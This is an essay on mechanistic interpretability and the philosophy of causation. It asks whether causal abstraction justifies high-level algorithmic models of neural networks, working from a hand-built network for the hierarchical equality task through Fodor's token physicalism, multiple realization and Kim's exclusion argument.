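# Does Causal Abstraction Justify High-Level Causal Models of Neural Networks?

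## Neural networks and algorithms as causal models

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by finding the procedure inside it. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic in which each unit combines numbers from the input or earlier units into a new number, its activation, and the last units give the answer. Training sets the weights, the multipliers that fix how strongly each unit affects the next, but an engineer can know every weight and still have little idea how the network solves its task. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, argue that even a complete mathematical description of a language model would, on its own, be useless for explaining the model's behaviour in a particular context.

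So researchers propose something shorter, an algorithm with a few steps that a person can follow, and claim that the network carries it out. Suppose a network has to compare two pairs of shapes, and a researcher reports that it "first checks whether the first pair matches". This is a causal claim. It means that some internal state of the network varies with whether the first pair matches, and that the final answer depends on this state. But the network contains only activations, perhaps billions of them, and none is labeled "first pair matches". We therefore need to say what must be true of those activations for the researcher to be right.

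### The hierarchical equality task

The psychologist David Premack introduced the experimental task now called hierarchical equality in 1983. The subject sees two pairs of objects and should answer "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs, and "no" otherwise. Two triangles followed by two squares get a "yes", as do a triangle and a square followed by a circle and a star. Two triangles followed by a circle and a star get a "no". The answer depends on a relation between relations, so psychologists have treated the task as a test of abstract thought. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, report that two-year-old children and chimpanzees can do it with some explicit help with symbols, while pigeons and most other primates have not managed it.

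Researchers disputed for two decades whether neural networks could do it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued around 2000 that standard networks could not learn even plain sameness in a way that carried over to new objects. In *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) trained networks on one set of objects and tested them on another that shared nothing with the first. They agreed with Marcus about networks in which each input dimension stands for one property or one object. But the networks learned the relation when each object was represented by a vector of random numbers or a vector shaped by earlier training. One network trained only on single pairs then solved the hierarchical task with no further training.

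We can know that a network answers correctly without knowing how it does so. The obvious hypothesis, for people and networks alike, is that the solver compares the first pair, compares the second, and then compares the two results. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) ask whether a trained network, given the objects w, x, y and z, computes "w = x" and "y = z" as intermediate values.

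### Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

A causal model is a set of variables. Whoever runs the model chooses the values of the input variables, and each other variable has a function that computes its value from the values of other variables, called its parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill. The gas level depends on the knob and on whether the gas is connected, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame and on whether anyone has put meat on the grill. With everything connected and the knob on high, solving the equations in order gives a high flame and well-done meat.

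An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding the function that normally determines it, and the rest of the model is computed as usual. To intervene on the flame, we replace its equation with "flame = low". The meat then comes out rare, but the knob and the gas level stay the same, because changing a variable affects only what it causes. We can use interventions to evaluate counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. In this model, "If the flame had been low, the meat would have been rare" is true, while "If the flame had been low, the knob would have been on low" is false, because the flame no longer depends on the knob after the intervention.

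The three-step hypothesis about the equality task is also a causal model, and Geiger, Harding and Icard write it out as a small circuit. For simplicity there are only two kinds of object, 0 and 1. The inputs A1 and A2 are the first pair, A3 and A4 the second, and three more variables do the work:

- B1 = 1 if A1 equals A2, otherwise 0 ("first pair same")
- B2 = 1 if A3 equals A4, otherwise 0 ("second pair same")
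- C = 1 if B1 equals B2, otherwise 0 (the answer, with 1 for "yes")

If the input is 1, 1, 0, 1, the first pair matches and the second does not, so B1 is 1, B2 is 0, and C is 0. An intervention can then set B2 to 1 without changing the input.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

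The answer flips to "yes", although A3 and A4 still differ. Interventions are informative because they can put the model in states like this one, which no input could produce. With two kinds of object, C is 1 exactly when an even number of the inputs are 1. An algorithm that compared A1 with A3, and A2 with A4, and then compared those two results would therefore give the same answer on all sixteen possible inputs, so input-output tests can't distinguish the two algorithms. They differ in which variables can be intervened on, since the alternative algorithm has no variable for "second pair same".

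### A network is a causal model too

A feedforward network, in which activations flow only from earlier layers to later ones, already fits the definition of a causal model. Its variables are its activations, and each activation's function multiplies the earlier activations by the weights, adds the results, and applies a simple non-linear step. The weights stay fixed during a run, so they are part of the functions.

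Geiger, Harding and Icard build a network of thirteen variables by hand for the equality task. It has four inputs (X1 to X4), a first layer of four units (here H1 to H4), a second layer of four (G1 to G4) and an output Y. The non-linear step, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

- H1 = ReLU(X1 − X2), H2 = ReLU(X2 − X1)
- H3 = ReLU(X3 − X4), H4 = ReLU(X4 − X3)
- G1 = ReLU(H1 + H2 − H3 − H4), G2 = ReLU(H3 + H4 − H1 − H2)
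- G3 = ReLU(H1 + H2), G4 = ReLU(H3 + H4)
- Y = ReLU(G1 + G2 − 0.99 × G3 − 0.99 × G4)

An output of 0 means "yes" and anything above 0 means "no". (The minus signs in the last line are essential: with plus signs, two mismatched pairs would get a "no".)

On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the only active unit in the first layer is H4, with a value of 1. In the second layer, G2 and G4 are both 1, so the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 and the answer is "no". If we set H4 to 0 without changing the input, every unit in the second layer drops to 0, the output drops to 0, and the answer becomes "yes", just as it did in the circuit when B2 changed to 1. One matching case proves little, and the theory of causal abstraction defines a full match between a network and an algorithm.

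A network's equations not only resemble those of a causal model but also correctly describe what happens when someone intervenes on the network. Anyone with access to the program that runs the network can pause it after a layer, overwrite a stored activation and let the computation continue. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that such control is unusual. Researchers can measure and set every small variable in a network with perfect precision, which nobody can do with the weather, a brain or an economy. The model describes the network's arithmetic but not the transistors that carry it out.

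So the causes are clear at the level of single activations, and the doubt concerns B1 and B2. In the handmade network, a reader can guess where "second pair same" is represented, because H3 and H4 are both 0 when the second pair matches and one of them is 1 when it does not. But according to Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, when a network of this general kind learns the task from examples, its weights give no insight into whether it implements the three-step algorithm.

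### What makes something a cause

All of this relies on interventionism, an account of causation whose best-known defender is the philosopher James Woodward. It holds that a cause is something whose manipulation would change the effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains this with a barometer. A falling needle is a good sign of a storm because low air pressure causes both, but the needle isn't a cause of the storm, since pushing it down by hand wouldn't change the weather. Woodward also requires that the manipulation take full control of the supposed cause, and that it not reach the effect by another route, share a hidden cause with the effect, or disturb the effect's other causes. For example, patients given a worthless pill may improve because being treated cheers them up, in which case handing out the pill affected them by a route other than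 the drug.

Researchers can often train a small classifier to read a fact off a network's activations, such as whether the second pair matches. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples. The ripples carry the information, but the pond doesn't use it. Similarly, an activation that tracks the match perfectly may have no effect on the network's answer, and only an intervention would show whether it does.

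Interventionism explains causation in terms of interventions, which are themselves causal, so it cannot reduce causation to anything else. Under rival process theories, one event causes another only if a continuous physical process connects them and transfers energy or some similar quantity. A gardener's failure to water a plant is therefore a cause of the plant's death under interventionism but not under process theories. Interventionism is the natural account to use for a network's activations, since a claim about which activations matter is already a claim about what would happen if someone changed them.

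For the researcher's report to be correct on this account, something in the network must take one value when the first pair matches and another when it does not, and setting it must change the answer in the way the algorithm specifies. Overwriting a single activation is a clean intervention, but "first pair same" may correspond to a pattern spread over many activations, and it is then unclear whether overwriting the pattern changes only that variable. The account also does not settle which patterns can count as "something in the network".

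### Three senses of "token"

Philosophers use "token" for a single instance and "type" for the kind it belongs to. Liebesman's *Types and Tokens* gives the example of a note to his daughter that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains two word types and four word tokens. The distinction also applies to events, so H4 taking the value 1 on one particular run of the network is a token event.

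Causal claims can also be token or type claims. *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives "The drought caused the famine" as a token causal claim, about one drought and one famine, and "drowsy driving causes crashes" as a type causal claim. In the handmade network, H4's being 1 was a cause of the answer "no" on the input 1, 1, 0, 1. On the input 1, 0, 0, 1, where both pairs differ, H4 is again 1 but the answer is "yes". Setting H4 to 0 changes that answer to "no", so here H4's being 1 was a cause of "yes". Both token claims are true, but neither supports a general rule about which answer an active H4 produces. A researcher who reports that a network checks the first pair is making a general claim, which is supposed to hold across runs.

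In the third sense, from machine learning, a token is a word or piece of a word that a language model takes as input or produces as output. "Text token" is a clearer name for it, particularly because the text tokens in a model's vocabulary are types in the philosopher's sense.

Liebesman notes that "mental states are physical states" is ambiguous. It could mean that each kind of mental state is a kind of physical state, or only that each particular mental state is some particular physical state. Jerry Fodor defended the philosophical view at issue in the 1970s. He held that a high-level causal claim needs only the weaker link, so each particular high-level event must be, or be realized by, some particular lower-level process, but the kinds need not match. The interpretability method relies on the claim that a network carries out an algorithm when some fixed rule maps the network's states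 to values of the algorithm's variables and, under that rule, interventions on the network have the effects that the algorithm predicts.

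## The view that high-level causes need only token-level correspondence

In the mid-twentieth century, many philosophers of science expected psychology, economics and biology to reduce to physics in the long run. Jerry Fodor, who called such fields the special sciences, thought this expectation confused a claim about events with a claim about theories. In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) accepted that everything that happens in a mind or a market is also a physical event, but argued that psychological and economic theories need not follow from physical ones. The same issue arises on a small scale in a trained network, where the activations correspond to physics and the researcher's algorithm to a special science.

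### What type-type reduction demands

Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when they mix it with something sour. Millikan (1999), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, uses this as the simple case of a successful reduction. Chemists identify baking soda with NaHCO3, the sour taste with hydrogen ions, and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide. Chemical theory then entails the cooks' law.

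Fodor puts the pattern in symbols. Let S1 and S2 be kinds from a special science and P1 and P2 kinds from physics. To reduce the law "S1 events bring about S2 events", a scientist needs three more statements:

- S1 ↔ P1 (every S1 event is a P1 event, and the other way round)
- S2 ↔ P2 (likewise for S2 and P2)
- P1 → P2 (P1 events bring about P2 events)

The statements with double arrows are bridge laws, which connect the vocabularies of the two sciences. Together with the physical law, they entail the special-science law. Bridge laws are a strong requirement, because each special-science kind must match a single physical kind, and the match must be a law of nature that holds in every case that could arise, including those that never do.

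Much then depends on what counts as a kind. Fodor's working rule is that the natural kinds of a science are the classes that appear in its laws. Many events consist of someone carrying something to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but no law applies to them for that reason, so they don't form a natural kind. Fodor admits that his rule is circular. People who disagree about kinds will probably disagree about laws too, and he does not know how to break out of the circle.

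### Multiple realization

Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good, is a generalization about monetary exchanges. Fodor points out that some exchanges involve strings of wampum, some dollar bills, and some a signature on a check. Each is a physical event, but a physical description covering all of them would be a long list of unrelated items joined by "or". At the end of history, someone with complete records might find a physical predicate that happened to fit every monetary exchange that had taken place. That correspondence would still not be a bridge law, because it would not have to hold for forms of money that people could have used but didn't.

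Philosophers call this multiple realization, and the standard example is pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* lists brain states in mammals, electronic states in suitably programmed computers and green slime in extraterrestrials as possible realizers. Fodor thought that brains might achieve the same psychological end by many neural means, and that machines with a psychology might have no neurons. He offered this as a bet about how the sciences would turn out and didn't claim to have proved it. According to the same encyclopedia, some reductionists now question whether mental kinds have many realizers.

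The premise is easy to check in a small network. In the handmade network for the equality task, "second pair differs" has two realizers, H3 active without H4 and H4 active without H3, but the algorithm gives both the same value.

### The weaker requirement

In place of reduction Fodor asks for token physicalism, the claim that every event the sciences deal with is a physical event. A bridge statement may then have a list on its right-hand side:

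S1 ↔ P1 or P2 or ... or Pn

Each item on the list leads to some realizer of S2 under its own physical law. Fodor denies that these laws combine into a further law about the whole list. For example, it is a law that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates, and a law that friction causes heat, but he does not think it is a law that sunlight-or-friction causes carbohydrates-or-heat.

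Most short summaries of the view omit a further condition. Fodor asks what evidence could support token physicalism if kinds do not match across levels, and answers that the realizers of a high-level kind must still share whatever properties determine that an event belongs to that kind. If psychologists classified mental states by the behavior they produce, for example, all the neural events that realize one mental state would need to have the same effects on behavior, however much they differed otherwise, and neuroscience might explain why they do. In a footnote, Fodor doubts that behavior is the right basis for classification. He thinks psychological states more likely correspond to the total states of an abstract automaton that models the organism, which is already close to the idea of an algorithm that a network implements.

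So the token-level view requires more than that everything be physical. The realizers of "second pair differs" must also be interchangeable as far as the algorithm is concerned. They are in the handmade network, since swapping the values of H3 and H4 never changes the output.

### Why high-level laws have exceptions

Under type-type reduction, a special-science law follows from bridge laws and physical laws, so it can have exceptions only if they do. But psychological generalizations do have exceptions. People sometimes fail to act on their intentions because they are tired or ill, and the explanation is physiological. A reductionist would have to allow exceptions to physical laws or to bridge laws. If the bridge laws had exceptions, some psychological events would not be physical events of the matching kind.

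Fodor's account avoids this. Suppose one realizer of S1 is an unusual physical state that no law connects with any realizer of S2. When that state realizes an S1 event, S2 does not follow, but every physical law still holds.

An unusual input produces such a case in the handmade network, where objects are normally 0 or 1. The first pair is 0, 1 and the second is 0, 300, and any activity in H3 or H4 counts as "second pair differs". Both pairs differ, so the algorithm's answer is "yes". In the network, H2 is 1 and H4 is 300, which makes G2 299, G3 1 and G4 300. The output is 299 − 0.99 × 301 = 1.01, and the network's answer is "no". The generalization "if both pairs differ, the answer is yes" fails here, although every equation in the network holds.

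We could get rid of such exceptions by dividing the high-level kinds until each had one realizer. Fodor objects that this would leave nothing to generalize about. If economists used a separate kind for every physical form of money, they could not describe what happens in monetary systems in general. He prefers to keep the kinds and tolerate the exceptions. That is reasonable for economics, but it weakens the test for high-level claims, because he sets no limit on how many exceptions a law can have before we should give it up.

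### Davidson's route

Donald Davidson reached a similar position from a different starting point. *Mental Events* begins with three principles that seem to conflict. The first is that some mental events cause physical events or have physical causes. The second is that wherever there is causation, a strict law covers the cause and the effect. The third is that there are no strict laws for predicting or explaining mental events.

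Davidson reconciles the three principles by distinguishing events from their descriptions. Causation relates particular events however we describe them, whereas a law covers events only under certain descriptions. Suppose a mental event, such as a decision, causes an arm to move. Some strict law covers the two events, and by the third principle it isn't a law about decisions. It must therefore be a physical law, so the decision must have a physical description, which makes it a physical event. He calls this position anomalous monism. On this view, we can know that a decision is identical with some physical event without knowing which one.

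Davidson denies that strict laws link the mental and the physical because we attribute beliefs by a standard that physical descriptions don't have to meet. To say what someone believes, we have to find a pattern of beliefs, desires and actions that makes reasonable sense overall. This argument doesn't depend on variety in the hardware. Davidson imagines trying to define the belief that there is life on Mars as saying "yes" when asked. The definition works only if the person understands English, meant to make the sound and took it as an answer, and each condition added to fix the definition is itself mental. He allows that a physical predicate might fit exactly the same events as a mental one, but says we would have no reason to believe the match was more than roughly true.

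Davidson's argument, unlike Fodor's, would therefore still hold if every mind were made of identical neurons. It is also less useful for interpretability research. We can decide whether two inputs are equal without a theory of the network's rationality, so "first pair same" lacks the feature that rules out strict laws about beliefs. Interventionists also do not require a strict law behind each causal claim. For networks, the case for token-level correspondence therefore has to rest mainly on Fodor's argument.

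Davidson's idea that mental characteristics depend on physical ones does carry over to networks. He means that two events can't be alike in every physical respect and differ mentally. Likewise, the same complete pattern of activations can't have two different high-level values.

### Kim on local reduction

In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, Jaegwon Kim (1992) accepts multiple realization but thinks philosophers drew the wrong lesson from it. He proposes that we look for bridge laws one type of structure at a time. Pain may have one physical basis in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians, but within each group it is a law that a creature is in pain exactly when it has that group's basis. Kim supports this with an example from engineering. Someone who designs a machine with a certain psychology has to control both when a state occurs and when it does not,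 and so needs a physical condition that is both necessary and sufficient for the state in that machine.

This casts doubt on pain as a general kind. On Kim's view, a kind with many realizers should be replaced by several narrower kinds, each of which reduces locally. McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed*, quotes and rejects Kim's conclusion that multiple realization would leave psychological kinds "disqualified as proper scientific kinds".

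Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, responds to each part, although he also criticizes Fodor's argument. He answers the claim that such kinds are unfit for science with an example from evolutionary biology. Fitness has a different physical basis in almost every organism, but models of how altruism evolves rely on it and would lose their generality without it. On local reduction, a defender of Fodor can reply that reduction raises several questions. If human pain reduces but pain in general doesn't, reductionism is right about human pain but wrong about any part of psychology that uses pain in general to explain things.

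Kim's proposal suits the interpretability researcher quite well. A claim that one trained network compares the first pair is already restricted to a single structure, and nobody expects the same units to do the job in the next network. But Kim also allows that a state may have alternative mechanisms within a single system, in which case its local basis is itself a list. "Second pair differs" is like this in the handmade network. Local reduction shortens the list of realizers, and a question remains about which states belong on it. (Kim's better-known objection, that low-level causes leave high-level ones nothing to do, is a separate argument.)

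### Sober and Ross on explanation

Sober argues against Hilary Putnam's claim that low-level facts fail to explain what high-level facts explain. Putnam's example is a wooden cube, 15/16 of an inch on each side, that goes through a square hole one inch wide but not through a round hole one inch across. Putnam said that the shapes explain this and the molecules don't. Sober replies that the molecular story is a perfectly good explanation with more detail than most people want. The peg's color, by contrast, explains nothing because it doesn't affect the result. High-level explanations apply to more cases while low-level ones give more detail, and Sober regards the choice between them as a matter of taste.

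He also thinks that details can matter a great deal. Suppose cigarette smoke always contains one of two carcinogens. The probability of cancer given smoking is then an average of the probabilities for the two carcinogens, weighted by how often each occurs. If one causes cancer in 30% of the smokers who inhale it and the other in 10%, and each is in half of all cigarettes, then 20% of smokers get cancer. If the more dangerous one spreads to 90% of cigarettes, the figure rises to 28%, though neither carcinogen has changed. A high-level regularity can thus depend on the mix of realizers in the population, so a regularity found in a network's behavior on one collection of inputs may not hold on another.

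Sober doubts that including a list joined by "or" in a law is as much of a problem as Fodor believes. "Water boils above 100 degrees" covers 101 degrees or 102 degrees or any higher temperature, and we still call it a law. Fodor had said that allowing such lists in laws means giving up his account of natural kinds. Sober agrees that this is a drawback, but it is not evidence that laws cannot contain such lists.

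Ross (2020), in *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective*, objects that Sober picked the wrong thing to explain. Nobody disputes that the carcinogen in one smoker's cigarettes can explain that smoker's cancer. But multiple realization appears only across many cases, so the relevant question is why lung cancer occurs in a population. A single carcinogen accounts for a fraction of the cases in a population, while smoking accounts for most of them, and getting people to stop smoking prevents cancer whichever carcinogen is involved. Ross takes this to be an objective difference in how much of the effect a cause controls. The philosopher Stephen Yablo gives a related example of a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. It is misleading to say that a scarlet target caused the pecking, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson one.

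A reductionist could instead offer the full list of low-level causes. Ross objects that it is unclear what it would mean to intervene on a list of alternatives, and that the list doesn't explain why such different causes have the same effect. Ross also notes that biologists don't explain retinitis pigmentosa, an eye disease, by listing its 75 to 300 known genetic causes. They look for a point where the causal paths meet, which is the death of light-sensitive cells in the retina. That point lies at a middle level, so Ross does not conclude that the highest-level explanation is always the best.

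Ross's complaint is somewhat unfair to Sober, who discusses laws separately from particular events. But it is right about the researcher's claim, which is meant to hold across inputs. A correct causal explanation of each run, activation by activation, would not establish that claim. The point about intervening on a list also applies. To set "second pair differs" in the handmade network, an experimenter has to choose between activating H3 and H4, and the high-level description does not specify which. The choice is harmless there because both have the same effect downstream, but in a trained network someone would have to check that this is so.

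### Do the particular events stay physical?

All of this assumes that one can hold token physicalism without type identity, which Hemmo and Shenker deny in *Why Functionalism Is a Form of ‘Token-Dualism’*. According to functionalism, something is a mental state because of its role, and quite different materials can fill that role. Hemmo and Shenker argue that if a kind really has many physical realizers, every particular instance of it must involve some non-physical fact. They conclude that the instances can be physical only if the kind is itself a physical kind. Their alternative, Flat Physicalism, takes its idea of a physical kind from statistical mechanics and treats multiple realization as an appearance that a good enough physics will explain.

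For example, countless arrangements of molecules give a gas the same average energy, but that average is itself a physical quantity, so the arrangements do share a physical property. Likewise, the two states listed under "second pair differs" in the handmade network share a property, because H3 + H4 is above 0 in both and 0 otherwise.

Fodor can reply that he already requires realizers to share the properties that fix their high-level kind. These can be relational facts about physical things, so he need not add anything non-physical. But he would deny that every shared property makes a physical kind, because many shared properties appear in no law of physics. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what counts as a kind. If any function of the activations can define a low-level kind, then type identity is easy to establish and the contrast with token-level correspondence nearly disappears.

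### From token causes to a causal model

The researcher's algorithm is a type-level model, with arrows between variables, whereas the token-level view is about particular events. In *Causal Bayes Nets and Token‑Causation*, Gebharter and Hüttemann (2023) ask whether such a model can be built from particular events alone. A causal Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, along with a probability distribution. Their procedure has two steps.

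They first consider every system of the relevant sort that the laws of nature allow, with background conditions fixed. If some value of X causes some value of Y in at least one of these systems, they count X as a cause of Y. They then use probabilities to separate direct causes from indirect ones. The direct causes of Y are the smallest set of causes such that, once we know their values, knowing the other causes gives no further information about Y.

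In their example, a general may order a hitman to blow up a building, and a backup should press the button if the hitman fails. At the first step, the general counts as a cause of the explosion. At the second, she no longer counts as a direct cause, because her order makes no further difference once we know who pressed the button.

The procedure needs three assumptions. The smallest set must be unique. The probabilities must satisfy the causal Markov condition, which means that each variable is independent of everything it does not affect once its direct causes are fixed. And a direct cause must make some difference to the probabilities, which rules out cases where opposite effects in different systems cancel out. Gebharter and Hüttemann stress that facts about token causation do not guarantee any of these assumptions.

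The procedure may not find a unique set of causes when they completely determine their effects, as they do in a network. On ordinary runs of the handmade network with objects 0 and 1, G1 and G2 together determine the output, and so do G3 and G4. The procedure therefore finds two equally small sets, although the output's equation contains all four units. An experimenter who can overwrite activations can avoid this problem by setting the units one at a time, which produces combinations that never occur on ordinary runs.

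Token-level causes also can't be recovered from a type-level model. For example, Suzy and Billy each throw a stone at a vase, and one hit is enough to break it. The type-level model is the same whether Suzy's stone arrives first, Billy's does, or they arrive together, so we can't use it to determine whose throw broke the vase. An advantage of this loss of detail is that philosophers who disagree about what caused the breaking in a particular case can usually accept the same type-level model.

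The result has a more basic limit for interpretability, because Gebharter and Hüttemann start with variables that are already defined. Someone has chosen "throws" and "does not throw" as the values and sorted every possible case under one or the other. The procedure then finds the causal arrows between variables, but it does not construct the variables from smaller ones, as a researcher must when faced with a few thousand activations.

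### Which groupings count

On the token-level view, a high-level causal claim can be true even if its kinds match no single low-level kind, it has exceptions, and every event it covers has a complete low-level explanation. For example, a researcher who says that a network compares the first pair need not find one neuron or fixed pattern that is present every time the pair matches.

The view gives no criterion for which groupings of low-level states count as a high-level kind. Economists did not need one for money, because people already used it and had a word for it, but there is no such practice for a network's states. Four units that can each be on or off have sixteen joint states, and there are 65,536 ways to label those states "same" or "different". Under every labeling, each instance of "same" is a particular pattern of activation, so token physicalism rules out none of the labelings.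 Putnam's later argument that ordinary objects implement any computation relies on this kind of freedom in grouping states.

Fodor's other conditions would exclude most of the labelings, since the states in a group must share the properties that determine the kind, and the kind must appear in laws. But he gives no independent way to identify those properties, and he admits that his account of kinds and laws is circular. According to Sober, Fodor later allowed a list into a bridge law if the list also appears in laws at its own level. The handmade network passes a test of that sort, because G4 responds to the sum of H3 and H4. But in a trained network, every unit in the next layer responds to its own weighted sum of the previous layer's activations. A grouping for each of those units would pass the test, whether or not it corresponded to any step in the algorithm.

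## The objection that the low level does all the causal work

Even if a researcher has found a good grouping, so that "second pair differs" covers network states that belong together, Jaegwon Kim's best-known objection still applies. The network's activations already determine its output, which seems to leave nothing for "second pair differs" to cause.

### Kim's exclusion argument

Kim aimed the argument at philosophers who think that minds depend on brains but do not reduce to them. Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, presents the problem as four claims that cannot all be true:

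- Mental properties are distinct from physical properties, although physical properties necessitate them.
- Every event has a complete causal explanation in terms of physical properties.
- Some events have causal explanations in terms of mental properties.
- If one set of properties gives a complete causal explanation of an event, no other properties causally explain it.

The last claim is the exclusion principle. Kim accepts it along with the second claim, and concludes that mental properties either are physical properties or cause nothing. Without the principle, every action would have two sufficient causes, as a death does when two bullets hit the victim at once. Stern and Eva (2020), in *Antireductionist Interventionism*, report Kim's view that effects do not routinely have two sufficient causes. Other philosophers have extended the argument from minds to any high-level property that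 can be realized in many ways.

For the input 1, 1, 0, 1 in the equality task, the handmade network's equations give the answer "no" from the activations without any reference to pairs. By the exclusion principle, the activations caused the "no" and "second pair differs" did not. The same reasoning would imply that every algorithm anyone attributes to a network is causally idle, whatever experiments showed. Fodor's token physicalism does not answer this objection, because Kim can agree that each high-level event is a physical event and still ask which of its properties caused the effect.

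### Causes as difference-makers

A condition can be enough for an outcome without causing it. A man who takes contraceptive pills will not become pregnant, but the pills are not the reason. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, use this example against the idea that causing something is just being sufficient for it. They require a cause to make a difference, and define this with two counterfactuals. The presence of F makes a difference to the presence of G when:

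- if F were present, G would be present;
- if F were absent, G would be absent.

We evaluate each counterfactual in the closest situations, those most like the actual one in the respects that matter. The first counterfactual is true only if G is present in all the closest situations with F, so it can be false even when F and G are both actually present.

Suppose a drug cures an illness at any dose of 150 mg or more, and a patient recovers after taking 150 mg. "More than 50 mg" fails the first condition, because patients who take 100 mg stay ill. "Exactly 150 mg" fails the second, because 200 mg would also have worked. "At least 150 mg" meets both conditions. Philosophers call a cause like this proportional to its effect, meaning that it includes enough detail to account for the effect and no more.

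List and Menzies apply the definition to an experiment by Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech, who recorded neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys. Their program used average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5% accuracy. Many patterns of individual firings produce the same average rate. If one pattern had not occurred, another that encoded the same intention would have led to the same reach, so List and Menzies count the intention, not the particular pattern, as the cause.

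List and Menzies's general result concerns a high-level property M, its actual realizer N, and an effect B. If M makes a difference to B, then N makes no difference to B exactly when B is present in some of the closest situations where N is absent but M remains. In this case, they call the relation between M and B realization-insensitive.

N is one way of having M, so the closest situations with N are among the closest with M. B is present in all of those, so N always meets the first condition. The second condition concerns the closest situations without N. If M is absent too, B is absent, because M makes a difference to B. B can therefore be present only where M has another realizer, and a single such situation is enough for N to fail the second condition.

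So a high-level cause can exclude its realizer, the reverse of what Kim expected. A realizer can also exclude the high-level cause, as Kim thought. If a pigeon pecks only at crimson, the target's being crimson makes a difference to whether the pigeon pecks, but the target's being red does not. Both levels can make a difference if the relation is realization-sensitive, meaning B is absent in all of the closest situations where M has another realizer. List and Menzies conclude that the exclusion principle, restated in terms of difference-makers, holds in some systems and fails in others.

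The handmade network can illustrate exclusion in both directions. For a case where the first pair matches and H4 is active, we can compare the original network with a damaged copy that has no connections from H3 to the second layer.

| H3 | H4 | Second pair | Answer, original network | Answer, damaged copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | differs | no | no |
| 1 | 0 | differs | no | yes |
| 0 | 0 | matches | yes | yes |

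In the original, "second pair differs" meets both conditions for the answer "no". "H4 is active" fails the second, because the answer is still "no" when H3 is active instead. In the damaged copy, "second pair differs" fails the first, because the answer is "yes" when H3 realizes it, while "H4 is active" now meets both. A researcher would be wrong to say that the damaged copy checks whether the second pair matches, and Kim would be right to prefer the low level in this case.

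These verdicts assume that swapping H3 and H4 gives one of the closest situations. If we measured closeness by the number of activations that change, the closest alternative would be to turn off only H4. The original network would then answer "yes", and "H4 is active" would also make a difference. List and Menzies accept that context determines which situations count, and argue that the special sciences usually expect their causal claims to hold when the realizer changes. The answers in the table are the same on either measure, so a researcher can report them without deciding what counts as a cause.

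The difference-maker can also lie between the two levels. Suppose objects can be any numbers and the first pair is 0, 1. The network then answers "yes" when H3 + H4 is between about 0.005 and 199, and "no" otherwise. "Second pair differs" is too broad a cause of the "yes", because it includes a gap of 300, for which the network answers "no". "H4 is 1" is too narrow, because other values in the range also produce a "yes". The difference-maker is a gap within that range, and the algorithm has no variable for it.

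Kim can reply that counterfactual dependence is not enough for causation. According to List and Menzies, he understands causation as the production of an effect, which he takes to be a stronger relation. They object that he never explains what production is. The reply would also exclude too much in a network. Transistors carry out the arithmetic, so if only the lowest level produces effects, H4 causes nothing either, and the argument rules out the activations along with the algorithm. Weslake argues more generally that an exclusion problem for mental variables is equally a problem for biological ones, and for any others above the most complete causal model.

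### Whether anyone can intervene on a high-level variable

List and Menzies rely on counterfactuals, but interventionists also require that an intervention on the high-level variable be possible. In *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, Baumgartner argues that no such intervention is possible under Woodward's original theory, and that the resulting exclusion argument rests on weaker premises than Kim's.

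The obstacle is Woodward's rule that an intervention must not disturb causes of the effect that lie on other routes. To change "second pair differs" to "second pair matches" on the input 1, 1, 0, 1, an experimenter has to change H4. But H4 is a cause of the output, and its route to the output does not pass through "second pair differs", because a property and its realizer are not cause and effect. So changing H4 breaks the rule. The same is true of any change to the high-level variable, since nobody can change it while holding its realizer fixed. No intervention on the variable is therefore possible, and by the definition it has no effects.

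Alexander Gebharter reaches a similar conclusion with causal Bayes nets. In Stern and Eva's reconstruction, a graph may contain arrows from realizers to high-level properties as well as from causes to effects, but no more arrows than the probabilities require. H3 and H4 fix the value of "second pair differs", so once we know them, it adds no information about the output, and the rule removes the arrow from it to the output. In *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience* (2024), Gebharter and Sekatskaya have since developed what they consider the strongest interventionist exclusion argument and proposed a way to overcome it.

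In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, Woodward (2011) replies that exclusion arguments rest on a mistake about what to hold fixed. An intervention on a high-level variable changes its realizer at the same time, and in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, Woodward (2022) denies that the realizer is a confounder, a separate influence that could distort the result. Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, works out the changes to interventionism that this requires. An intervention may then also influence the effect through the target variable's realizer, and a researcher testing for causation need not hold the realizer fixed but must still hold ordinary confounders fixed.

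The reply draws on cases where one variable is defined in terms of others. Total cholesterol is the sum of high-density and low-density cholesterol, so nobody can change the total while holding both parts constant. It would be a mistake to require such a change before asking how the total affects heart disease.

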